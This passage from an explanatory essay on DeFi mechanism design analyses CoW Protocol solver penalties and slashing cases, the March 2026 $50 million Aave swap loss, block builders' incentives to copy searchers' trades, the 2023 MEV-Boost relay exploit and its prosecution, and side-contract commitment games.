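extra cost of delivering > lost reward + capped penalty = 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 DAI.

For a bid with a thin margin, a 0.015% rise in the price of WETH is enough to make paying the penalty cheaper than settling. If ETH has an annual volatility of 60%, it typically moves about four times that much in 36 seconds. CoW Protocol states that it chose the penalty caps so that solvers would still settle with high probability. The penalty alone doesn't seem large enough to achieve this for such a bid, although a solver that settles in the first block or keeps a larger cut is less exposed to price changes.

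The incentive is weakest for very large orders, because the cap stops rising at $200,000.

| Value of the order | Highest penalty | Share of the order |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $0.20 | 0.01% |
| $14,000 | $1.40 | 0.01% |
| $200,000 | $20 | 0.01% |
| $50 million | $20 | 0.00004% |

Higher penalties would also lower solvers' bids, as *How penalties affect bidding of solvers* showed in February 2026, when the cap was still the same for every order. Without a cap, a solver with a 90% chance of settling should bid only 90% of the surplus it can deliver, or $90 on a route worth $100. With a cap of $20, it can bid nearly $98. The cap gives the trader a better price when settlement succeeds, but weaker protection against solvers that fail on purpose.

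The same post models a solver that plans to fail most of the time. The solver can deliver $10 of surplus for certain, and there is a 10% chance that the price will move in its favour and add another $500. (On an order of $1 million, this takes a move of only 0.05%.) If it intends to settle either way, it can afford to bid 10 + 0.1 × 500 = $60. But it could instead settle only if the price moves, and pay the $20 penalty otherwise. It can then bid up to $330, because even against a runner-up who also bids 330, it breaks even:

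0.1 × (510 − 330) − 0.9 × 20 = 0.

The gambler beats the honest bid of $60, and the order goes unfilled nine times out of ten. The post calls the model artificial but adds that ordinary price movements create a similar incentive, and that strong competition can lead solvers to overbid and then fail. The chosen quoter on UniswapX has the same option for free, while CoW Protocol charges up to $20 for it.

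Failures are common but hard to interpret. In a reply to the post, the team behind the solver Wraxyn counted 568 failed settlements among 5,000 auctions it had won over about 49 days. It attributed 63 of the failures to CoW Protocol's standard driver, which had sent valid solutions too late. The team also objected that the penalty assumes the runner-up would have succeeded, when a sudden price change might have made both solvers fail. *Move Solver Rewards Mechanism from Theory to Practice* had made the same objection to an earlier version of the rule.

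CoW Protocol subtracts penalties from a solver's weekly rewards. If the balance is negative, the protocol pays nothing and records the debt in a contract, according to CoW Protocol's *Solver competition accounting process*. Defaults also lower a solver's success rate, which reduces its share of the weekly fund that rewards losing bids. A solver that wins the same order three times and settles it only on the third has a success rate of one third. Habitual default therefore costs more than the capped penalties alone, but one default on an exceptionally large order still costs little.

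*Dynamic Penalties for ePBS* addresses a similar option held by Ethereum's block builders. It proposes penalties that are normally small but rise steeply when many deliveries fail. A version for solvers would penalize occasional bad luck only lightly, but it too would do little about a single default.

### Fair prices, repayment and slashing

A solver can settle on time and still give Ana a poor price. For such cases, *CIP-11* proposed announcing what counts as misconduct, checking settlements afterwards and letting CoW DAO vote to slash the offender's bond, which means taking part of it.

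The most precise of these rules is EBBO, short for Ethereum's best bid and offer. Ana must receive at least as much as she could have got by trading on a list of major exchanges, directly or through one of a few common tokens. After a large trade had gone badly, *CIP-52* (Chris, Angelidakis and Henneke, 2024) proposed a procedure for enforcing the rule. CoW Protocol's *EBBO violations* gives the current version.

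1. The core team, Ana or anyone else reports the trade within three months. The core team identifies a better route that existed at some point between the start of the auction and the settlement. The difference is what the solver owes.
2. The solver can object within 72 hours by naming a different point in that period. The core team may then calculate a new route for that point, which the solver can't challenge.
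3. The solver has 72 hours from the notification to repay Ana directly. If it does, the case is closed.
4. If it doesn't, the core team removes it from the approved list and publishes the calculation. After another 72 hours, the case goes to a vote of CoW DAO. If the vote passes, Ana is repaid out of the bond. If it fails, the solver returns.

There is no minimum shortfall, because solvers could then cheat by slightly less. However, a solver that repays promptly owes only what Ana lost, so underpaying her can be profitable on average if it expects to escape detection even occasionally, unless it fears exclusion for repeated violations.

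A 2025 case shows that detection can be slow. A solver had been shifting traders' surplus to CoW AMMs, pools that trade through CoW Protocol's auctions. The core team's monitoring had raised alerts, but the team was too busy to investigate them in time, according to *Recent surplus shifting issues involving CoW AMMs*. In one transaction, the trader received 29.64 cbBTC, a token that represents bitcoin. The routes covered by EBBO would have paid only 25.97, so the solver easily complied with that rule. A more complicated route through Uniswap would have paid 29.67. Under a separate rule against shifting surplus, the core team held that the solver owed at least the difference, worth about 0.86 ETH. In several other cases, the solver repaid the full amount it had shifted.

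CoW DAO has slashed bonds after at least two incidents, both accidents in which the protocol lost its own money. In February 2023, a hacker took $166,183 in fees from the settlement contract through a faulty contract belonging to the solver Barter, which had joined 11 days earlier. Barter had replaced the faulty contract but forgotten to cancel the old one's permission to withdraw tokens. Anna (2023), in *CIP-22*, found gross negligence but no malice, and 99.9% of the votes supported slashing.

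In November 2024, a bug in a contract deployed by the solver GlueX let bots withdraw $76,783, most of it within five minutes. *CIP-55* (Chris and Angelidakis, 2024) reports that the core team needed 38 minutes to stop the withdrawals. Barter had repaid the shared pool within hours, and GlueX had done so by the next day, so the votes only moved money that CoW DAO had already recovered.

These cases are good evidence that bonds work as insurance when a solver wants to stay in business, but they provide little evidence about a solver that cheats and leaves, especially if the order is worth much more than the bond.

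### The swap of 12 March 2026

The largest failure so far broke none of the settlement contract's rules. A trader went to the website of Aave, a lending protocol, to swap $50.4 million of aEthUSDT for aEthAAVE. These interest-earning tokens represent deposits on Aave, the first of the dollar token USDT and the second of Aave's own token, AAVE. The website sent such swaps to CoW Protocol. The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems after $50 million DeFi swap* (2026) compares the two organisations' accounts of what followed.

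Three solvers returned quotes. The best quotes offered AAVE worth $5 million to $6 million, already a loss of about 90%. CoW Protocol simulates a trade to verify the quote before using it, and an old setting rejected any trade that needed more than 12 million units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computation. The better quotes failed this test. The only quote that passed came from a solver that CoW Protocol calls Solver A, which offered about 329 AAVE, worth roughly $36,000.

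The website warned of "High price impact (99.9%)" and required the trader to tick a box accepting a possible loss of 100%, which the trader did on a phone. The software subtracted a 1.21% slippage tolerance from the quote, so the trader signed a fill-or-kill order for at least 324.94 AAVE, according to Rekt's *Price Impact Kills* (2026).

The auction could still have produced a better result than the quote. Solver E found a much better route and won two auctions, but didn't submit a transaction after either. It then stopped bidding, and Solver B, whose bids had been getting worse with each auction, won the third by default.

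Solver B redeemed the aEthUSDT for USDT and exchanged that for 17,957 WETH on Uniswap. At the rate of about $2,300 per ETH that Rekt uses elsewhere, the WETH was worth only $41 million, so roughly $9 million had already been lost, although Rekt describes this step as normally priced. Solver B then swapped all the WETH in a SushiSwap pool that held 17.65 WETH and 331.63 AAVE, about $74,000 in total. This was more than a thousand times the pool's WETH balance, and it bought nearly all of the pool's AAVE. The trader received 327.24 aEthAAVE, slightly more than the signed minimum.

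The pool now held nearly 18,000 WETH and hardly any AAVE, so anyone with some AAVE could buy the WETH for a tiny fraction of its value. A bot did this in the next transaction and paid Titan, the block builder, most of the profit for its place in the block. Rekt reports the following split of the money.

| Who gained | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Titan (including $1.2 million for Lido, which proposed the block) | $34.3 million |
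| The bot | $12.5 million |
| Depositors in the pools | $3.5 million |

Rekt found that the SushiSwap pool was untouched until the trader's transaction, so the bot's trade was a backrun, not the sandwich attack described in reports cited by The Block. The bot took the value the trader lost but did not cause the loss.

### Illiquidity or a chain of failures

Aave and CoW Protocol published their accounts two days later. Aave blamed the routing of a large trade through a market with little liquidity. It distinguished price impact, the effect of a trade's own size on the price, from slippage, a change in price after the quote. yyctrader's *CoW Swap Points to Legacy Code and Solver Failures in $50M Loss* reports Aave's argument that the quote was already 99.9% below the market value when the trader accepted it. An internal record confirmed that the trader had ticked the box.

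CoW Protocol described a chain of failures in its own system, including the gas ceiling, Solver E's missing transactions and a possible leak. It also admitted that the auction couldn't detect a solver that repeatedly won an order without settling it. It wrote that a checkbox was "a blunt instrument when the stakes reach $50M" and that it should aim higher than "technically correct".

The gas ceiling probably mattered less than the headlines suggested, because the best quoted route would have failed anyway. That route needed about 20 million units of gas, according to Live Bitcoin News' *CoW Protocol Breaks Down $50M Aave v3 Trade Disaster* (2026), and Ethereum has not allowed a single transaction to use that much since a recent upgrade. If Solver E relied on a similar route, that might explain why its transactions never appeared. CoW Protocol was still investigating and had not given a reason.

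The evidence for a leak is a label on Etherscan, a website that displays Ethereum transactions. Solver B had sent the transaction through a private channel, but Etherscan marked it "confirmed within 30 seconds", a label it gives only to transactions it has seen in the public queue. CoW Protocol thought the leak had probably helped the backrunners. The leak can't explain the price the trader got, since nobody altered the SushiSwap pool beforehand.

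Solver E's default was costly, but even a settlement at the best quotes would have left the trader with only $5 million to $6 million. So about $45 million of the loss came from selling so much at once in such a thin market, as Aave argued. CoW Protocol's failures can account for most of the rest. The penalty could hardly have deterred Solver E, because under the present formula each missed settlement would cost it at most $20. Removing the cap might not have changed much, because a defaulting solver owes only the runner-up's score, and Solver B's final bid beat the trader's minimum by just 2.3 AAVE, or about $250, though its earlier bids had been better.

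Other critics focused on Aave's website. Marc Zeller, who had just announced that his organisation was leaving Aave after a long dispute, said the version of the site that Aave replaced in December 2025 had refused trades with slippage above roughly 30%. An article by Ehsan, summarised in Flashbots' newsletter, alleges that the website showed a good quote and then submitted a much worse order, although better liquidity was available. This allegation conflicts with Aave's record of the 99.9% warning.

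CoW Protocol has removed the gas ceiling. Aave introduced Aave Shield, which blocks swaps with a price impact above 25% unless the user turns Shield off. Aave also promised to return its fee of $110,368, which it had first estimated at $600,000.

### A limit taken from a quote

The settlement contract enforced everything the trader had signed. The signature was valid, the transfers were atomic, and the amount received exceeded the minimum. By CoW Protocol's own measure, the trade produced a surplus of about $250.

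The trader's threat point, however, was keeping tokens worth $50.4 million, and a limit near that value would have ruled out any trade. The signed order instead accepted less than a thousandth of that value. Enforcing a commitment protects the person who made it only if its conditions reflect what that person wants, and the conditions in this order reflected Solver A's quote.

EBBO probably didn't help either. Its reference routes use a fixed list of exchanges, and the trader's aEthUSDT had to pass through Aave, which isn't on the list, before it could reach most of those exchanges.

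Software could refuse such orders, but CoW Protocol argued that blocking them takes away a choice people may need in a crash, when selling at a terrible price can be better than not selling. Aave Shield is a reasonable compromise because it stops people who haven't understood the warning and lets the others proceed.

Another remedy is to base the limit on something other than the solvers' quotes. Milkman, the contract that sets an order's minimum from a live price feed, would have required AAVE worth close to $50 million if the feed was accurate and the trader had set a normal tolerance. No solver could have paid that, so the order would have expired.

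The original problem can still occur in CoW Protocol's quoting system. If at least one quote passes verification, the system ignores all those that don't, so a single terrible quote can displace better ones that fail for some other reason. The rewards for quoting don't correct this either. *CIP-72* proposed paying only solvers that later bid at least as well as they had quoted. The current rule instead pays for quotes close to the price at which the order executes. By that standard, Solver A's quote of 329 AAVE was accurate to within 1%.

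## Block builders who see commitments before they bind

Program equilibrium theory assumes a machine that runs every program as written and has no stake in the result. Mediators in game theory likewise follow their rule even if they could gain by breaking it. Ethereum comes close to this once a transaction is in a block. But block builders are businesses, and they can read the transactions before the block is final.

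Every 12 seconds, Ethereum picks one of its validators, the participants who maintain the chain, to propose the next block. Most proposers buy a finished block from a builder. The builder runs an auction among searchers, who send it bundles of transactions, each with a tip that serves as a sealed bid. Three builders held nearly all of the market in a mid-2026 snapshot from Rated's *PBS Landscape*, with Titan at 51%, BuilderNet at 30% and Quasar at 15%.

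A contract enforces Ana's minimum price, so none of this puts it at risk. The risk falls on people whose profit depends on the builder keeping its word, mainly searchers, but also solvers and fillers whose transactions show how they found a good price.

### Cheating with an innocent explanation

Auction theory usually assumes that auctioneers follow their own rules. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) drops this assumption. Its auctioneer talks to each bidder privately and can break the rules. A deviation is safe if no bidder can detect it, because everything each bidder sees could also have happened in an honest auction with different rivals. An auction is credible if the auctioneer can't gain from any safe deviation.

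Suppose a bidder offers $100 in a second-price auction, wins and has to pay $99. Perhaps somebody else bid $99, or the next bid was $60 and the auctioneer invented a higher one. The bidder can't tell, so the auction isn't credible. In a first-price auction, winners pay their own bids, so the auctioneer can't raise the price by inventing another bid.

Akbarpour and Li prove, under standard assumptions, that the first-price auction is the only credible revenue-maximising auction in which everyone bids once and only the winner pays. They also show that the ascending auction is the only credible revenue-maximising auction that lets bidders bid honestly without worrying about strategy. An auctioneer who invents bids in an ascending auction risks driving the real bidders away.

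Builders already run sealed first-price auctions, but these results assume an auctioneer that wants revenue and has no use for the item. A searcher's bid contains the trade that earns the profit, so a builder can drop the winning bundle, make the trade itself and keep the proceeds. The searcher sees only that it lost, which could also happen because a rival bid more.

The first-price auction has other weaknesses. *Very Credible Auction* (2026) points out that a winner who bid less than the item is worth would still accept a slightly higher price, so an auctioneer could ask for more. A searcher's signed transaction largely prevents this by fixing the payment. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) considers secret deals between the auctioneer and one bidder, which may undermine a first-price auction but not an optimal ascending one. Such deals are a realistic worry when a builder belongs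 to a trading firm.

### A risky bid or a safe one

In *Imperfect Commitment in Maximal Extractable Value Auctions* (2026), Adadurov, Barseghyan and colleagues at the blockchain company nuConstruct model a builder who may copy a searcher's winning trade. The trade is worth v, and the builder could capture a share γ of that value by copying it. With probability ε, the builder defects, copying the trade whenever that earns more than the searcher's tip. If it copies the trade, the searcher's transaction fails and the searcher pays nothing, so the builder gains γv but loses the tip.

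A searcher can respond in two ways. It can make the bid it would make in an honest first-price auction, β, and accept the risk. Or it can bid γv, which leaves the builder nothing to gain by copying. If it has the highest bid, its expected profit is

risky bid: (1 − ε)(v − β)

safe bid: (1 − γ)v.

Take a trade worth $100 with γ at 0.74, and suppose the ordinary bid is $60. The safe bid is $74, which leaves a certain $26. If ε is 0.2, the risky bid earns 0.8 × 40 = $32 on average and is the better choice. If ε is 0.5, it earns only $20. The searcher is indifferent when

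ε = (γv − β) ÷ (v − β) = 14 ÷ 40 = 0.35.

Adadurov and colleagues assume that searchers bid a larger share of v when v is larger. Bidding safely then costs relatively little on a valuable trade, as the second row shows for ε = 0.2.

| Value of the trade | Ordinary bid | Safe bid | Profit from risky bid | Profit from safe bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $60 | $74 | $32 | $26 |
| $1,000 | $700 | $740 | $240 | $260 |

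Somewhere between these values lies a cutoff. Searchers below it take the risk, and searchers above it bid γv. (The risky bid itself doesn't depend on ε, because the danger reduces the profit from every risky bid in the same proportion.)

The builder can therefore profit from its bad reputation without copying anything. The searcher with the $1,000 trade pays $40 more than it would pay an honest builder. If γv exceeds the ordinary bid on every trade, the builder earns most when searchers are certain that it will defect, because they all bid γv and leave nothing worth copying. Folk theorems also rely on threats that nobody has to carry out in equilibrium, but they use them to enforce an agreement among the players, while this threat moves money from the searchers to the builder running the auction. The result assumes a fixed number of searchers, and in practice some would probably leave.

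The share a builder can copy depends partly on who may settle a protocol's orders. CoW Protocol's contract accepts settlements only from approved solvers, so any other builder can't copy a settlement but could still trade ahead of it. Anyone may fill a UniswapX order after the exclusive period, so a builder could then, in principle, copy a filler's transaction.

### How much builders could take

Adadurov and colleagues estimated the sums involved from 2.2 million Ethereum transactions made from September 2024 to August 2025. The trades were worth $168.5 million, and searchers tipped builders $101.3 million of that. If the model is right, the share that searchers tip should rise with the value of the trade and then level off at γ, where searchers switch to safe bids. Adadurov and colleagues therefore estimated γ from the share tipped on the most valuable trades.

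| Type of trade | Average share tipped | Estimated γ | Total tips | Exposed to defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich attacks | 95% | Close to 1 | $57.8 million | $7.3 million |
| Arbitrage | 67% | 0.74 | $18.3 million | $24.3 million |
| Backruns | 76% | 0.70 | $18.3 million | $5.5 million |
| Liquidations | 68% | 0.88 | $7.0 million | $12.4 million |

Arbitrage here means profiting from price differences without following a particular user's trade. In a liquidation, someone repays a loan that has become too risky and receives collateral worth more than the repayment. Sandwich attacks are easy to copy, but a builder would gain little by copying them because searchers already pay out nearly everything they earn from them in tips.

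The last column totals about $49.4 million, or 48.8% of all tips. It is an estimate of what builders could have gained by copying trades, and the study presents no evidence that any builder did so.

The true exposure may also be much smaller, because a few very valuable trades with small tips account for much of the total. Arbitrage tips averaged 67% of a trade's value, but together they came to only 35% of the total value of those trades. In the model, searchers with the most valuable trades are the ones who should bid enough to be safe. Since some of them tipped so little, either they trusted the builder, or their trades were harder to copy than the estimate of γ implies and the money was never exposed.

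The estimates of γ have a similar weakness, because tips would also rise and then level off in honest auctions if more searchers competed for bigger prizes. The figure for liquidations is especially uncertain, as it is based on 4,759 transactions and contradicts the study's prediction that liquidations would be hard to copy.

Switching to an ascending or second-price auction wouldn't stop a builder from copying the winning trade, and in a second-price auction the builder could also invent the second price. But a forum post, also titled *Imperfect Commitment in Maximal Extractable Value Auctions*, cites the same team's earlier finding that these formats could raise 14% to 28% more revenue when searchers' valuations are moderately correlated.

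### When reputation is enough

The forum post also asks whether the prospect of future business could keep a builder honest. Let π be the builder's monthly tips and Δ what it could gain by defecting in one month. Searchers notice with probability p and then leave for good. The builder values a dollar next month at δ dollars today. Its income, in today's money, is

if it stays honest: π ÷ (1 − δ)

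if it defects once: π + Δ + (1 − p) × δπ ÷ (1 − δ).

The first month's tips appear in both lines and cancel out. Honesty pays as long as the gain is no larger than the expected loss of future tips:

Δ ≤ p × δπ ÷ (1 − δ).

If m is the gain measured in months of tips (Δ ÷ π), this becomes

δ ≥ m ÷ (m + p).

For the builder beaverbuild, the post gives average tips of $3.74 million a month and an exposure of $10.10 million, so m is 2.70. If searchers have a 10% chance of noticing, δ must be at least 2.70 ÷ 2.80, or about 0.964. Compounded over twelve months, this means the builder stays honest if a dollar a year from now is worth at least 65 cents to it today, which is true of most firms. If the chance of detection is 1%, the twelve-month threshold rises to 96 cents, and a firm that wants a return of more than about 4.5% a year would defect.

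However, the post compares a year's exposure with one month's tips, as though the builder could copy a year's trades before anyone noticed. Spreading the exposure over twelve months reduces m to about 0.225 and changes the result substantially.

| Chance of detection | Annual threshold in the post (m = 2.70) | Annual threshold with monthly exposure (m = 0.225) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.02 | 0.00 |
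| 10% | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.95 |

With this correction, reputation looks adequate unless detection is very rare. If detection becomes ten times rarer, the future business at stake must be worth ten times as much to have the same effect.

Detection may well be that rare. The searcher can see in the finished block that somebody else made the trade, but can't tell whether it was a rival or the builder using another address. The post also assumes that all searchers leave a builder they catch. Avoiding Titan would mean giving up about half of all blocks, so some searchers might stay.

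The temptation is also occasionally far larger than average. The bot that backran the $50 million Aave swap in March 2026 kept about $12.5 million, more than five times the monthly tips that the post reports for Titan, which built that block.

Large trading firms can punish a builder more effectively than newcomers can, so reputation protects them better. Rosenmayr and Samadi (2026), in *The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part II*, estimate that 12 of the 50 addresses that pay the most for priority in a block deal almost exclusively with Titan. (Their firm, Greenfield, has invested in CoW Protocol, nuConstruct and Titan's parent company.) A firm that sends one builder thousands of trades can watch for an unexplained drop in its success rate, and the builder would lose a lot of business if the firm left.

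### BuilderNet and protected hardware

BuilderNet is instead designed to prevent the builder's operator from seeing the trades. Flashbots, Beaverbuild and the software company Nethermind ran it at launch. According to BuilderNet's launch announcement, each operator runs an open-source builder inside protected hardware (a trusted execution environment, or TEE), which is also meant to stop the operator from tampering with the code. Searchers send encrypted bundles, which the operators' machines share with each other.

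Searchers can check the code before they trust it by compiling the published software themselves and comparing its fingerprint with the one the hardware reports, as the forum thread *Questions about BuilderNet Block‑Building, Refund Rule, and TEE Guarantees* explains. BuilderNet also pays refunds based on how much less the best block would have been worth without each transaction. CoW Protocol's reference score uses the same idea to calculate solver rewards.

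In the nuConstruct data, searchers paid BuilderNet tips worth only 12.3% of the total value of their trades, the lowest share of any major builder. The forum post attributes this to BuilderNet's hardware, which prevents copying, so searchers can make their ordinary bids instead of bidding γv. According to the post, BuilderNet also received trades with $23 million of the estimated exposure, nearly half of the total, which suggests that searchers send their most copyable trades to the one builder that can't copy them.

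The missing premium probably does not fully explain the 12.3%. BuilderNet's unweighted average tip was about 78%, close to Titan's 80% and beaverbuild's 81%, so a small number of very large trades must have pulled the value-weighted figure down. Nearly all of BuilderNet's estimated exposure came from arbitrage and liquidations. Small arbitrage trades, whose searchers pay no premium in the model, carried tips of roughly 45%, and the model assumes that this share rises with value. Large arbitrage trades should therefore have carried tips well over 12.3% even if searchers had no fear of copying.

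One possible reason is that these trades had few competitors. Another is that some came from firms with ties to an operator, which may have had less reason to tip generously. Rosenmayr and Samadi found that SCP, the trading firm behind Beaverbuild, sends some of its arbitrage only to BuilderNet. (It is unclear whether the nuConstruct data include those trades, because they depend on prices outside the blockchain.)

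Later changes in the market also don't fit the post's account well. In 2025, BuilderNet announced that Beaverbuild would retire its builder and move its customers to the network. Much of that business went to Titan instead, according to Rosenmayr and Samadi, who attribute the shift to execution quality, speed, reliability and custom services. Titan now builds about half of all blocks but accounts for 80% to 85% of builder surplus, the value that stays with builders before later refunds. Many of the most valuable transactions therefore go to a builder that doesn't offer BuilderNet's protection.

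This is weaker evidence against the post than it first appears. The largest customer to end its exclusive arrangement with Beaverbuild was a bot named jaredfromsubway, which now sends its bundles to all the major builders. It specialises in sandwich attacks, and sandwich attackers have the least to lose from being copied. Traders whose strategies are easy to copy may still value the hardware. For the market as a whole, though, better service seems to have mattered more than the hardware.

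The hardware is also vulnerable to physical attack. In 2025, researchers published attacks that intercept data with a device placed between a processor and its memory, and one team demonstrated this on a BuilderNet machine in a laboratory. Flashbots replied that the attacks require physical access, which BuilderNet's operators don't have, because they must be approved and run their machines in vetted cloud data centres. This is a reasonable defence of the live system, but searchers must still trust the cloud companies and whoever approves the operators, as well as the processor. The forum post's assumption that ε is exactly zero at BuilderNet is therefore too strong.

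### The relay incident of April 2023

Builders face a similar danger from the proposers who choose their blocks. A proposer who saw a block's contents before committing to it could take the profitable trades and leave the rest. MEV-Boost, the software most validators use, prevents this with an intermediary called a relay. The relay first shows the proposer only a header, a short summary of the block. After the proposer signs the header, the relay reveals the contents.

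Signing normally binds the proposer. To publish a different block afterwards, the proposer would have to sign two blocks for the same turn, and the second would have to overtake the one the relay had already begun to spread.

In April 2023, a proposer got a relay to reveal a block's contents without committing to that block. Flashbots' *Post mortem* (2023) explains that the relay checked the proposer's signature but not whether the signed header was valid. The proposer signed an invalid header, so the network rejected the relay's block, but the relay still revealed the contents. The proposer then published its own version, which had no competing block to beat, and took about $20 million from several sandwich bots.

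The bots had responded to the attacker's bait transactions, relying on their own purchases and sales staying together in a bundle. Builders enforce that rule but the blockchain doesn't, so the proposer could include one part of a sandwich without the other. A CoW Protocol settlement is a single transaction, so nobody can split it this way.

The program game avoids this problem because its programs are final by assumption. The relay treated a signature as proof that the proposer could no longer change its choice, but in this case the proposer still could.

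Relays now reveal a block's contents only after they have published the block successfully. They also refuse requests that arrive more than three seconds into a proposer's turn. The limit was initially two seconds, but some honest validators missed their turns, so the relays extended it. Checking that one side is bound before the other reveals anything takes time, and a proposer has only a few seconds. The added checks slowed the relays, and Konstantopoulos and Neuder (2023) describe a brief period of instability on 6 April, when the network discarded more blocks than usual.

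US prosecutors charged two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, with wire fraud and several conspiracies over the incident, which they said involved $25 million. The trial ended in November 2025 with a deadlocked jury. Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers on 16 November 2026, ruling that the government had failed to prove a material misrepresentation, which wire fraud requires (Toon, 2026, *Code is Law*). According to *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026), the false entries in the header did not affect how the relay behaved.

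Clarke accepted that the scheme "may have frustrated the spirit" of MEV-Boost's design, but described Ethereum as an adversarial environment without terms of use. The ruling covers only the crimes charged and doesn't decide whether the brothers acted rightly or broke other laws. It suggests that searchers can't count on fraud law to protect them where the software doesn't. The law might treat a builder differently if it had explicitly promised not to copy trades, because the promise itself could be a misrepresentation.

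## Commitments that respond to other commitments, and AI agents

The conditional orders described so far respond only to prices, balances and the time, although their code could also read other people's orders. A contract that responded to other contracts could do more of what Tennenholtz's programs do. It could make cooperation possible where a plain order can't, but people could also use it to make threats.

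### The advantage of committing first

Suppose Ana owns something worth $900 to her and $1,000 to Ben, so a sale creates a total gain of $100. They bargain in whole dollars. Ana deploys a contract that nobody can change and that rejects any price below $999. Ben can pay $999 and gain $1, or walk away with nothing. He pays, and Ana gains $99. If Ben had deployed first, with an unchangeable contract that caps the price at $901, he would have gained the $99. If both deploy these contracts before seeing the other's, no price satisfies both and no trade occurs.

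Being first is worth $98 to either Ana or Ben. On a blockchain, the block builder decides who is first, so each might offer the builder up to $98 to go first, and the builder could end up with nearly the whole gain.

Ben can protect himself with a contract that depends on Ana's. It pays $950 if she has deployed no contract that sets a higher price, and otherwise never buys. Ana then gains $50 by selling at that price and nothing by deploying her $999 contract. But this works only if Ben deploys his contract first, and he could also have used it to demand a $99 gain for himself.

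An ordinary order is a weak threat. If another seller accepts $950, Ben can ignore Ana's demand for $999. CoW Protocol also lets Ana cancel her order before settlement, so Ben can wait for her to back down.

### Contracts as cuts in a game tree

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, draw a game as a tree with a branch for every possible move and the players' payoffs at the endpoints. Solving the game means working out what the last player would do, then moving backwards. A contract affects the other players only by ruling out some of its owner's moves, so deploying one amounts to cutting those branches from the tree, as long as the game can still reach an end.

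In an example from *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023), the first player chooses whether to give the second a coin, and the second then chooses whether to set off a nuclear weapon that would destroy them both. Without contracts, the first player keeps the coin because the second would not carry out a threat to set off the weapon. If she can use a contract to remove her option of doing nothing when he keeps the coin, he hands it over.

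With one contract, this is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. With two, the first contract can also depend on the second one's terms, as Ben's does above. Deploying first is never a disadvantage in this model, because a player can always choose an empty contract that cuts nothing.

The number of possible contracts grows very quickly. If a player has 20 choices between two moves, they can keep both moves or cut either one at each choice, which gives up to 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, different cuts. Each further contract multiplies the possibilities again.

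| Contracts | What players can see | Difficulty of finding the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| None | All earlier moves | Proportional to the size of the tree |
| Two | All earlier moves | Proportional to the size of the tree times the number of endpoints |
| Three | All earlier moves | Conjectured to be NP-complete |
| No limit | All earlier moves | PSPACE-hard |
| One | Only some earlier moves | NP-complete |

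The fast method for two contracts works up from the endpoints instead of listing the cuts. It records which outcomes the first player can bring about, either directly or by threatening the second player with something worse. With more contracts, the first player needs a contract that works whatever the second deploys, given how the third would respond to both, and so on. PSPACE is a class of problems that includes NP and probably many harder ones, so a general method that is always fast for large games with many contracts is very unlikely to exist.

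This makes it hard to certify that a complicated protocol is safe. It also gives less protection against attackers than one might hope, because an attacker needs only a profitable contract, not the best possible one.

### Games that survive side contracts

Landis and Schwartzbach use the term "side contract" for a contract that a player deploys to influence another game. They call a game resilient if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when every player can deploy one, in any order. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) proves that a game that is resilient with a given number of contracts is also resilient with fewer. A three-player game shows that the reverse isn't true. Ana moves first and goes left or right. If she goes left, Carol chooses outcome 1 or 2. If she goes right, Ben chooses outcome 3 or 4.

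| Player | Ranking of the outcomes, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Ana | 4, 3, 1, 2 |
| Ben | 3, 1, 4, 2 |
| Carol | 3, 2, 1, 4 |

Without contracts, Ana goes right and Ben picks outcome 3. No single contract changes this. But if Ana can deploy a contract and Ben can deploy one after her, she can threaten to go left unless he commits to outcome 4. Going left leads to outcome 2, which is the worst outcome for Ben, so he commits.

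Carol can protect Ben if she deploys before both him and Ana, with a contract that chooses outcome 1 if Ana makes her threat. Ben prefers outcome 1 to outcome 4, so the threat fails and the result is outcome 3 again. If Carol deploys last, she can't help, because she would have to accept outcome 1 when she could have outcome 2, and the others know she won't.

A contract that makes a threat can require the victim to deploy one exact text, as Landis and Schwartzbach point out, so it doesn't have to analyse anyone's code. Requiring identical texts makes cooperation fragile, but it doesn't hinder threats, because the person making the threat supplies the text.

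Landis and Schwartzbach test two escrow contracts, which hold a buyer's payment while a sale goes through. The first, by Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, is for digital goods. The seller publishes a hash of the item, and both sides put down a deposit. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the contract hashes the delivered item, and whoever was in the wrong loses their deposit.

Suppose the item is worth $150 to Ben, the price is $100 and each deposit is $20. Normally Ana delivers, Ben accepts and he gains $50. But Ana could first deploy a contract that delivers the right item only if Ben has bound himself to dispute it anyway. If he complies, he gets the item but loses his deposit, gaining $30. If he refuses, she sends the wrong item and he gets his money back, gaining nothing, so he complies.

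Ben's ability to commit makes him vulnerable. Without it, he would accept the item once he had it, whatever he had promised, and Ana's threat would be pointless. The design therefore works if only one party uses a contract, but fails if both do and the seller's comes first.

This attack isn't very convincing. Ana receives $100 whether or not Ben disputes, and she would lose $20 if she had to carry out the threat. The proof assumes that players who are otherwise indifferent prefer to hurt each other. A deposit above $50 would also stop the attack in this simplified version, although Landis and Schwartzbach state that the attack works with any deposit in the full design.

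The second design, by Schwartzbach, uses an outside judge who sometimes makes mistakes. If Ana forced Ben into a false dispute, she would have to put down a deposit herself and risk losing it. With a price and deposit of $100 each and a judge who is wrong 10% of the time, she would get 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = $80 on average instead of $100. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that this design is resilient in either order.

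Their more worrying example concerns the fees that users pay for space in a block. Three people want two places, and they value a place at $6, $10 and $12. If they know each other's values, the two highest bidders each pay just over $6. But the person with the $12 value could deploy a contract that bids almost nothing if the others commit to bidding even less, and otherwise makes the ordinary bid. That person would then get one place, and the other two would have an equal chance of getting the second.

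| Average gain | Ordinary auction | With side contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Person with the $6 value | $0 | $3 |
| Person with the $10 value | $4 | $5 |
| Person with the $12 value | $6 | $12 |
| Block producer | $12 | About $0 |

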